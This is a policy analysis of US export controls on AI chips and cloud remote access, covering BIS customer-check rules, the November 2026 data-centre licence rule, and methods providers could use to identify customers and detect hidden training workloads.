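BIS could also require customer checks more directly, by making them a condition of receiving controlled chips. In October 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User programme, described in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The programme lets approved data centres receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each export. It covers countries where the chips need a licence, except those in Country Group D:5.

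An applicant must list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevents it, and describe any dealings with organisations on US restriction lists, including the Entity List and the SDN list. Its government must give the United States assurances about how the data centre will use the technology. After approval, the data centre must allow on-site reviews and report to BIS twice a year on its chips, its customers and how those customers use the computing power. BIS can add conditions, such as barring anyone who works for an Entity List organisation or limiting how much computing power the data centre sells to "countries of concern".

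This programme is much more demanding than the 2024 proposal, since BIS learns the customers' names and can have some of them turned away. But it is voluntary, and a Malaysian company that could import H100s without a licence had no reason to join. BIS split the programme into "universal" and "national" versions in January 2025 (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). That change was part of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, so the status of the new versions is uncertain.

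The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China attached KYC conditions to individual licences. BIS agreed to consider applications case by case for chips such as the H200, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets a long list of conditions. Several concern remote use:

- No one on the Entity List, no military or military-intelligence user and no one covered by certain sanctions may have remote access to the chips.
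- The exporter must obtain and submit a description of the recipient's KYC procedures for keeping out these users, as well as anyone working on weapons of mass destruction.
- The exporter must list every intended remote IaaS user that is in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.
- If the recipient rents out the chips, it may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on them.

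The condition on algorithms goes beyond chip rental. For example, a Chinese cloud company could not train a model on licensed H200s and then offer a missile laboratory access to the model.

The three sets of rules differ in what they demand:

| | 2024 KYC proposal | Data Center Validated End User programme | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the customers | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Approved data centres outside D:5 countries | Recipients of licensed chips in China and Macau |
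| Whom they must refuse | Only customers under a special measure | Depends on the conditions; can include Entity List organisations | Entity List organisations, military users and some others |
| What BIS learns about customers | Names only in reports on very large training runs, unless it asks | Names and uses, twice a year | Names of remote users linked to eight places |
| Binding | No | On data centres that join | On licensed exports of the chips it covers |

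A cloud company in Beijing that bought H200s under the January 2026 policy had to keep Northwestern Polytechnical University from using them, while an American company with the same chips in Virginia could generally rent them to the university.

The conditions for China may be hard to enforce. The exporter depends on what the Chinese recipient tells it, and the rule does not specify what information the recipient must collect from its customers. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of the certifications, but it would presumably struggle to inspect a Chinese data centre's customer records without Beijing's cooperation.

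### A reseller on AWS and a neocloud in Singapore

The 2024 proposal would have covered Yunda, the reseller that bought time on AWS for Shenzhen University, if its contract was with Amazon's American company rather than a foreign subsidiary. AWS would have had to verify who Yunda was and who owned it, and make sure Yunda ran its own checks. Yunda would have had to record the university's name, payment details and internet addresses before giving it access.

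Those records could have stayed with Yunda. AWS would have sent Commerce a description of Yunda's programme and the number of its customers, so the university's name would have been disclosed only if an official or AWS asked for it. The purchase was also far too small to require a training report. Eight A100s running at peak speed for just under four months would do about 2.5 × 10^22 operations, roughly one four-thousandth of the threshold. Even if AWS had learned the university's name, the proposal would not have required it to close the account.

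The proposed rule would have been harder to apply to a longer chain of resellers. It defines a foreign reseller as someone who has opened an account to resell the service. If Yunda had sold its time to a second reseller and handed over the login, the second reseller might not have met that definition, and it is unclear whether anyone would have had to identify the university at the end of the chain.

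The proposal would not have covered Megaspeed's Malaysian business. It applies to cloud services that a US person owns or that operate on US territory, regardless of the chips' origin. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company, so it was not selling a US cloud product as long as it or its Malaysian subsidiary owned the servers. Aivres, the Californian company that took Megaspeed's largest server orders, would not have had to check the eventual users either, because selling a server is not IaaS. Megaspeed would have had to identify Apex only if it had rented the servers from an American provider and resold the time.

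## What a cloud provider can learn about a customer and its workload

The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have given cloud providers names, addresses and payment details. But to keep a barred military user off rented chips, a provider has to know who its customer is, who is behind it and what the chips are computing. Providers already hold a lot of data about a customer's stated identity, and they can pay to investigate its ownership. They mostly observe the computing from outside, because they do not normally read customers' code or data.

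### The name on the account

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed people at six of them. They found that providers already collect most of the contact, payment and access details that the 2024 proposal would require, as well as the type and language of the customer's device. Providers use this information to send bills and catch fraud.

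Cloud providers can also check customers against US restriction lists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that chip exporters screen customers against the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists and three others, and a cloud provider could use the same lists. Screening works well when a listed organisation opens an account under its own name.

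Information about a customer is less useful if the customer lies, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of it. Honest records can also be insufficient. Paratera, the PLA's supplier, apparently also appears in English as Beijing Parallel Technology, so a search for one name could miss the other. A reseller's account, like Yunda's on AWS, can be truthful without showing who the reseller's customers are.

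*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that identity checks and reports to the government would close the gap that let Chinese entities use restricted chips undetected. That seems right for customers who deal directly with the provider and give their real names, as long as a rule then requires the provider to refuse them.

### The people behind the account

Egan and Heim (2023) made the most detailed early proposal for checking more than a customer's name, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under their scheme, a provider would identify a large customer's directors, senior managers, board members and beneficial owners, and check the answers against government registries. It would ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. It would then watch for changes, such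 as a customer buying much more computing than its stated project needed.

The provider would report customers that matched a government profile of high-risk customers. Besides a listing, warning signs could include managers with ties to a country of concern, heavy data traffic to or from such a country, and funding from an unclear source.

Egan and Heim would apply all this only to customers whose total computing reached a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Few customers buy that much, and those that do usually negotiate with a sales team and reserve thousands of chips in advance, so the provider already knows about them. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would alert the provider to customers whose use was growing toward it. They expected most customers to fall either far below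 the threshold or well above it. They based this on prices and the small number of leading AI developers, and did not test it on customer records.

The threshold suits Egan and Heim's main concern, powerful general-purpose models, but it is too high to catch the known military and university rentals. Shenzhen University paid about $28,000 for its time on AWS, far below $50 million, and even the PLA's framework contract with Paratera was worth less than $3 million. Apex's monthly agreements with Megaspeed, by contrast, would have passed $50 million in the fourth month. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computing, and leave those to other safeguards.

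Above the threshold, the usual way to defeat an ownership check is to use a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and hides the real owner. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using commercial software that searches corporate filings for hidden links, though it can find only what its database contains. They rate such enhanced checks "medium", meaning they give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor can get round them. They did not test the checks, so the rating is their judgment.

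### What banks' experience suggests

Egan and Heim draw on American banks' half century of experience with customer-reporting duties. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also made customers more evasive. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring that Congress later made a crime.

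Shell companies remained a problem even after banks had learned to comply. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, had so much trouble with them that it created a register in which companies would name the people who control them, starting in January 2024. The need for a register after banks had checked customers for decades suggests that those checks were missing a good deal. Egan and Heim hoped the register would help with cloud customers as well. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, the kind a barred user might set up to look like a domestic customer.

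Egan and Heim cite no measurement of the share of shell companies that banks detect, so we cannot apply a success rate from banking to the cloud. Banking does give an idea of the cost, since financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022. That covers much more than identity checks, but it is more than 200 times BIS's highest cost estimate for the 2024 cloud proposal. A cloud industry that spends far less should not expect to detect well-made shell companies better than banks do, unless it concentrates on a small number of customers.

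### How much computing a customer uses

Identity checks depend on what the customer discloses. The provider can measure the amount of computing for itself. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, told BIS that providers can monitor and limit each customer's use from ordinary billing records. Researchers call this compute accounting. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

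FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Northwestern Polytechnical University's contract was for eight H200s over seven months. An H200 has the same peak speed at 16-bit precision as an H100, so the chips could have done at most about 1.5 × 10^23 operations at that precision. At 40 percent utilisation, meaning that they averaged 40 percent of their peak speed, they would have done about 6 × 10^22. The supplier knows every number except utilisation from its invoice, and the customer would find it hard to falsify them.

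The total amount of computation does not show how the customer divided it among tasks. A customer could use eight chips for seven months to train one model, train fifty, or answer questions with a finished model. The number of operations measured can also overstate the useful work, because chips sometimes repeat a calculation when that is faster than fetching the saved result.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a customer's total chip-hours with its declared uses. If the declared jobs account for only 60 percent of the chip-hours, the other 40 percent needs explaining. This would expose an undeclared project, but not a missile simulation declared as civil engineering, because the declared hours would still match the total.

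### What kind of work the chips are doing

The provider can learn more from signals the machines give off. The table draws on Heim and colleagues' survey of the data providers hold.

| Data | What it can reveal | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours, maximum computing | Yes | Hardly |
| Power draw and network traffic | Which machines work together; whether the job resembles training | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
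| Activity inside each server | A closer estimate of the amount and type of work | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | What the program is and what it works on | Normally not | Yes, by encryption |

A customer that reserves thousands of chips on a fast internal network for three months is probably training a large model. Steady activity, regular traffic between the machines and little outside traffic would strengthen that guess. Training also draws a lot of power for a long time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against relying on the number of bits in each calculation to tell training from inference (running a finished model), because developers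 use low-precision numbers for both.

Researchers have tested several of these signals. Heim and colleagues describe software that was trained on over 3,000 computing jobs and told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, where software and hardware vary more than in a laboratory.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier used the readings to separate training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. This works because training includes a step that calculates how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as many operations as running the model forward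 on the same data.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training. The classifier still detected at least 99.6 percent of the disguised jobs that ran on several chips. It did worst against single-chip disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier, detecting 43 to 87 percent of them when the disguise was new to it. These results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings, which is reasonable for virtual machines, but a customer that rents a whole server might be able to falsify them.

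An external sensor would be harder to fool. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The four ways they tried to disguise training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They measured only one chip, so it is still unclear how well the method would work on others.

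*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the power draw of a whole data centre. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the building's power draw a rhythm. In a simulation, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. A meter for the whole building does not show which tenant is responsible, so the method would help an outside inspector more than a cloud company investigating one account.

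### Whether the work serves a weapon

All four sets of experiments sorted jobs by type. None was designed to identify a job's purpose, which a chip's power draw probably does not reveal.

With a good classifier, Northwestern Polytechnical University's supplier might have detected that the A100s it rented out for simulations were running scientific software and not training a model. It could not have used the classifier to determine whether the software was simulating a missile or an airliner, because the difference is in the shape that the engineer loads into the software. Similarly, a vaccine company and a biological weapons programme could train the same type of protein model on the same number of chips for the same number of weeks.

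Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could not verify what data a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Even with full access to what a customer stored, a provider could not always detect a plan to cause harm. For example, a customer could train a model on public protein data in the cloud, then download it and use it harmfully elsewhere.

The provider can still ask what the computing is for and compare the answer with the customer's business. A small biology laboratory that suddenly wants thousands of chips, for example, should have to explain why. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "low", because a moderately well-funded adversary could set up or buy a company whose business made the request look normal, and a university with both civilian and military research would not need such a company.

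### Why rare offenders produce mostly false alarms

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider has a million customers and that 100 of them are barred users in disguise. Its check catches 90 percent of barred users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

100 × 0.90 = 90 true alarms

999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If each alarm took an investigator a day, checking them all would take more than 40 people a full year. The provider also could not close every flagged account, because it would lose about 10,000 legitimate customers to remove 90 barred ones.

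Now suppose the provider checks only its 2,000 largest customers. The result depends on how many of the 100 barred users are among them.

| Customers checked | Barred users among them | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Barred users missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Largest 2,000 | 100 | 90 | 19 | 83% | 10 |
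| Largest 2,000 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 48% | 82 |
| Largest 2,000 | 2 | About 2 | 20 | 8% | 98 |

Limiting the check to large customers keeps the number of alarms manageable, but the alarms are reliable only if barred users tend to be large customers. Most of the known rentals by Chinese universities and institutes were small. A size limit therefore makes sense for a rule aimed at large clusters, but it would do little to stop a laboratory from renting eight chips.

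A provider could instead run a second check on everyone the first one flagged. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 true alarms and 100 false ones. Real checks would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag an honest company with complicated foreign ownership.

The same difficulty applies to the workload classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. About 62 percent of their runs were training, and 97 percent of the classifier's alarms were correct. If a provider used it on 10,000 jobs that customers had declared as inference, and 100 of them were really training, it would raise about 99 true alarms and 303 false ones. The provider could make the classifier less sensitive, but would then miss more training. Even a correct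 alarm would show only that a customer had misdescribed its work, not that the customer was barred.

Heim and colleagues think that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest that providers first ask customers to declare large jobs, then run the classifier, and investigate further when the result is doubtful.

### Encrypted work and several providers

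Confidential computing would limit the provider's view further. It uses a protected area of the chip, available on the H100 and some other recent processors, to hide a customer's code and data from the machine's owner. The provider could not inspect them even with permission, but it would still know how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

The same technology could one day help with verification by letting a customer prove a single fact, such as that it did not train on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use. A proof about the dataset would also not show the model's purpose.

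A customer could also spread its work over several providers, each of which would see only its own part. This resembles structuring, in which people split bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements. Splitting a large training run this way used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that newer methods need much less communication and make such splitting far more feasible, but describes the likelihood of anyone trying it as uncertain.

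Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They work through possible structuring strategies and argue that their method would detect them efficiently. Their argument depends on assumptions about what cloud providers can observe, and Rahman and Tajdari point out that each provider would first have to recognise training on its own machines.

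Providers would probably also have to share information about their customers. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict this, and ask the authorities to publish guidance. They also point to cryptographic methods that let two companies identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Banks already exchange information about suspected fraud. But splitting work across providers only helps a customer stay below a size threshold, and a barred user that needs eight chips is already below it.

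### The privacy objection

Customers trust cloud companies with trade secrets and personal data, and many would object to more monitoring, particularly if the results might reach a foreign government. When the comment period on the 2024 proposal closed, Lawfare warned that the rules could raise concerns among allies as well as adversaries about privacy, dependence on large American technology companies and the reach of US law. These concerns have some basis, as Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. The industry has also resisted, with The Record reporting that Amazon had co-led a report to the president criticising the White House's plans for customer checks.

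Supporters reply that providers already have most of the useful information in their billing systems. A provider could keep the information there and disclose it only after suspecting a violation or receiving a legal demand. Rahman and Tajdari add that their readings measure the physical effects of a computation and reveal nothing about its content. Under Egan and Heim's threshold, nearly all customers would also avoid the more intrusive questions about owners and purposes.

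This answer works well for chip counts and hours, but less well for detailed physical measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used such signals to recover the design and weights of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal routing. A monitor that recorded everything a sensor could pick up might therefore be used to steal from customers. But it may not need to record that much. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings a second. The lower rate would reduce what a monitor could leak, but probably wouldn't eliminate the risk.

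## The November 2026 licence rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies

On 19 November 2026, BIS published an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR, requiring a licence for controlled chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. Data centres outside the United States that rent out controlled chips on a large scale have therefore had a legal reason since that date to find out where their customers are headquartered.

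When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) stated, unusually for an agency describing its own regulation, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury Secretary had publicly complained about how slowly Commerce was acting against Megaspeed. Before the rule was published, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help Commerce answer its critics.

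### How section 744.24 works

Under the new section, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a controlled chip needs a licence if they know, at the time, that it will go into a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP. The section does not require a licence for renting out access to the chip. Logging in to a server from Beijing is still not an export, and BIS has not withdrawn its 2009 opinion to that effect.

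A server maker with an order from a Malaysian cloud company first needs to find out whom the data centre will serve. If it knows that Chinese companies will use more than the threshold, it must get a licence before it ships. The EAR define knowledge broadly, so the maker cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to check their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers, even through other companies.

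The licence requirement continues after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 to serve online shops, and in 2027 it offers 800 of them to an AI developer in Beijing. The chips stay where they are, but their end use changes, which the EAR can treat as an in-country transfer. BIS requires the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. For a large foreign data centre, the licence requirement for chips therefore works almost like a licence requirement for renting them out.

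The section covers both tiers of AI chips in ECCN 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the ".z" servers, and related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which has its own paragraph in 3A090.

The rule also has no *de minimis* exemption. The EAR normally do not apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. According to Morrison Foerster, a company that knows of the forbidden use cannot rely on that exemption for American chips built into a foreign machine. The change probably matters little for AI servers, since the chips account for most of the price, but it stops a seller from bundling a few servers into a much larger foreign-made system and arguing that the American share is too small to count.

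### The threshold in chips

Aggregate TPP is a simple sum. BIS's instructions for licence applications, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, tell applicants to add up the TPP of each chip. For the H100, with a TPP of 15,824, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

So 758 H100s stay below it and 759 exceed it. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each.

The GB200 is a Blackwell product that Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72 chips. Each chip does about 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

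TPP of one chip = 2,500 × 16 = 40,000

TPP of one rack = 72 × 40,000 = 2,880,000

12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2 racks

Four full racks stay just under the threshold, and a fifth exceeds it. The same sum for other chips gives:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | In whole servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 servers of eight |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 servers of eight |
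| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers of eight |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks of 72 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 215 | 27 servers of eight |

Indosat reportedly paid about $100 million, or $3.1 million a rack, for the 32 Blackwell racks that INF Tech was to use in Indonesia. At that price, enough hardware to reach the threshold would cost roughly $13 million.

Most of the offshore deals reported in the press are far above this threshold. If INF Tech's racks held GB200s, their TPP would total about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be 108 times the threshold. Northwestern Polytechnical University's rental of eight H200s came to only about 1 percent of it. BIS has aimed the rule at companies that train and run large AI models, not at individual laboratories.

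TPP is also a rate, so the threshold does not limit how long a customer can spend training a model. A Chinese customer that uses 759 H100s for a week is over the threshold, while one that uses 750 for three years is under it.

BIS describes the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments. It does, but a large difference remains. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence to buy one H100. A data centre that rents H100s to that subsidiary needs a licence under the new section only when the subsidiary and any other such customers together have the use of 759.

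### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to the combined total across all "linked data centers", so a provider cannot stay under it simply by dividing a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, a provider might give Chinese customers 500 H100s near Kuala Lumpur and another 500 in Thailand, which is about 7.9 million at each site. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the provider needs a licence.

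Large cloud companies routinely copy data and move work between sites, so many of their data centres might count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and says the threshold and the aggregation method are key issues for public comment.

Their advice suggests that chips may be hard to count in the shared pools many clouds run, where the same chip may serve a Chinese company in the morning and a Japanese one in the afternoon. It is unclear whether that chip counts in full, by the hour, or only when enough others are serving Chinese customers at the same moment. Operators that rent out whole servers on long contracts can avoid the question, but those that rent virtual machines by the hour probably can't without changing how they assign them.

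### Exemptions, licence reviews and existing services

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could greatly benefit ByteDance and Alibaba, which both run such systems on a huge scale.

The exemption will also be hard to check. A recommender runs on the same chips as a language model, and a customer could switch from training one to training the other overnight. The classifiers that researchers have tested can separate training from other work, but recommenders need training too. The provider would have to rely largely on what the customer told it, unless the contract gave it a right to investigate. It is also unclear how to treat a tenant that uses 600 H100s for recommendations and 600 for language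 models. If the chips used for exempt work are not counted, that tenant is under the threshold.

When a licence is required, BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. Its policy on some purchases is stricter. When BIS relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China and Macau in January 2026, it kept the presumption of denial for companies from D:5 countries that want the chips elsewhere. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would therefore probably be refused if it asked to buy H200s for Malaysia, but a Malaysian company that asked to buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary would get a case-by-case review. The written policy still makes renting easier than buying, although BIS may refuse nearly all applicants.

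Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to have "obtained" a licence to continue or else "face future export restrictions". A data centre whose application is still pending at BIS on that date could therefore face restrictions because of a delay it did not cause.

The penalty is also vague. "Future export restrictions" sounds like a threat to cut the operator off from new chips rather than a statement that each further day of service breaks the law. The threat may be enough to deter an operator that wants to buy every new generation of Nvidia hardware, but an operator has less to lose if it already has the chips it needs and a Chinese tenant willing to pay for them until they wear out.

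A shorter concession covers goods that were already in transit when the rule took effect. They have 30 days to arrive under the old terms if they meet certain conditions.

### The licence requirement for five countries

Under the second large change, controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from those countries too high. The requirement has no threshold and applies regardless of whom the data centre serves. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

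The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that the exporter reports the shipment. BIS has posted reporting instructions on its website and warns that they may change. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its Malaysian data centres without individual licences, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence for every order. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says the rule brings significantly more scrutiny to sales to third-party data centres. In these five countries, local neoclouds will face most of that scrutiny.

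The exemption for American companies covers only this requirement. They still need a licence under section 744.24 if they serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The two requirements combine as follows for chips that a company buys after 19 November 2026, assuming that it is not linked to any other site and has no other Chinese customers:

| Data centre | Customer and number of H100s | Five-country licence | Section 744.24 licence |
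|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Malaysian shops, 1,000 | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Beijing AI developer, 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| American company, in Malaysia | Beijing AI developer, 1,000 | No, if the exporter reports it | Yes |
| Japanese company, in Japan | Beijing AI developer, 1,000 | No | Yes |
| Japanese company, in Japan | Beijing AI developer, 500 | No | No |
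| American company, in Virginia | Beijing AI developer, 1,000 | No | No |

The five-country requirement may be the more important of the two for users below the threshold. BIS can now attach conditions when a Malaysian company buys chips for use in Malaysia. It could require the buyer to deny access to everyone on the Entity List, even a university that wants to use only eight chips, as it already does for licensed exports to China. The requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries. If Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's blacklisted Malaysian subsidiary, has to sell its servers, a local buyer will need a licence.

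BIS has also tried to give the governments concerned a reason to help. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system among the possible consequences. Foreign companies that take part in evasion could be added to the Entity List. Import restrictions could hurt a country's exporters of unrelated goods, such as furniture or palm oil, as well as its data centres.

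### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. The framework had also restated some older requirements, and BIS issued its May 2026 guidance partly because exporters could not tell which of these still applied.

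The November rule formally removes the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It restores the earlier requirements for countries in the EAR's national security, missile technology or arms embargo groups. With the five additions, BIS has returned to requiring licences for a list of countries, rather than worldwide as the framework would have done.

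BIS kept two parts of the framework, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Section 744.24 depends on the second. Without it, a processor shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan might never come under US jurisdiction, in which case BIS could not require a licence for it, whoever the tenant was.

The rule also affects companies that want to have their own AI chips made. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. Factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a place where AI chips can't be sent without a licence. A Chinese company that loses its rented cluster will therefore find it harder to have a foreign factory make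 chips of its own design as a replacement.

### Chips that stay in the United States

Under the new rule, a Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in Virginia without a licence. The licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and moving a server from Texas to Virginia is none of these. BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", but its statement of the rule's purpose refers to computing power in foreign data centres.

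*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* supports this reading, finding that the rule does not entirely overturn BIS's earlier position on remote access. To go further, BIS would probably need power over remote access itself. The bill would give it that power, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

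The result is hard to defend in principle, because a Beijing developer that has to leave a Malaysian data centre could look for the same chips in the United States, where ByteDance was already reported to be renting from Oracle. The US government does have more control there. It can demand an American provider's records, and the ban on knowingly supporting military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction applies to every provider on US soil, but those powers help most once somebody suspects the customer.

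It is less certain whether a provider's American sites could count toward its foreign total. If a Virginia data centre is linked to one in Japan, the Virginia site's Chinese customers might push the Japanese site over the threshold. As Morrison Foerster report it, the definition of linked data centres depends on how the sites work together and does not mention borders.

### Small rentals and several providers

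The new section does not apply below 12,000,000 TPP. BIS set this limit deliberately, to control "significant" volumes of computing. The older restrictions on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction still cover small rentals, but only when the provider knows of the forbidden use.

Lawyers' accounts differ on whose computing counts toward the total. Morrison Foerster writes of access by "companies" with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau, which suggests adding all of them together. Wiley Rein's alert refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own allowance. BIS's explanation of the rule uses both the singular and the plural. A data centre with ten Chinese tenants using 100 H100s each would need a licence only if their computing is added together. That seems the more natural reading of "aggregate", and it suits the rule's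 purpose better, but a provider with many small Chinese customers has good reason to ask BIS.

The rule is clearer for a customer that divides its work among unconnected providers. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies in three countries without exceeding it. Training a model across distant sites would be slower than training it on one cluster, but dividing the work would cause much less slowdown for running finished models or training several smaller ones.

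The rule is harder to apply when several providers share a building. Three neoclouds might each lease a hall in the same Japanese data centre and each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies. Together they would supply about 14.2 million TPP, but each would know only about its own customers, and the building's owner may not know about any of those customers. Even if the combined total counts, the licence requirement depends on knowledge, and possibly nobody involved knows the total.

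### Front companies and relocated companies

The rule can still apply when the customer is a front company with an address in Singapore. BIS's description covers "direct or indirect access", and computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted entity. If a Singaporean front company rents 2,000 H100s and gives the login to a developer in Beijing, the provider is supplying the developer indirectly. The same applies if the provider rents to a reseller with Chinese customers. In practice, the front company is protected because the provider does not know who the real user is.

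Apex is Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, so establishing that its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China would have required no such investigation. The hardware orders in Megaspeed's records closely match Apex's contracts. Had the rule been in force in 2024, Speedmatrix and its suppliers would have needed licences for the servers on two separate grounds.

The rule is harder to apply to a company that really has moved. Suppose a Chinese entrepreneur founds an AI company, moves its management to Singapore and owns all the shares personally. The company then has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, so under a test based on headquarters it seems to fall outside the rule, even if most of its engineers stay in Shanghai.

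BIS's call for due diligence on ownership and control by "persons" in D:5 countries is wider than that test. BIS probably regards Chinese ownership as a warning sign that a provider has to resolve before it can say that it did not know, rather than as enough on its own to trigger the licence requirement. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), a legal note on the May guidance, had already advised exporters to check beneficial owners under the older rule on purchases. Neither the note nor BIS's explanation gives a test for a genuine headquarters, so a company with a rented office in Singapore and a board that meets in Hangzhou could plausibly argue that it is headquartered in either place.

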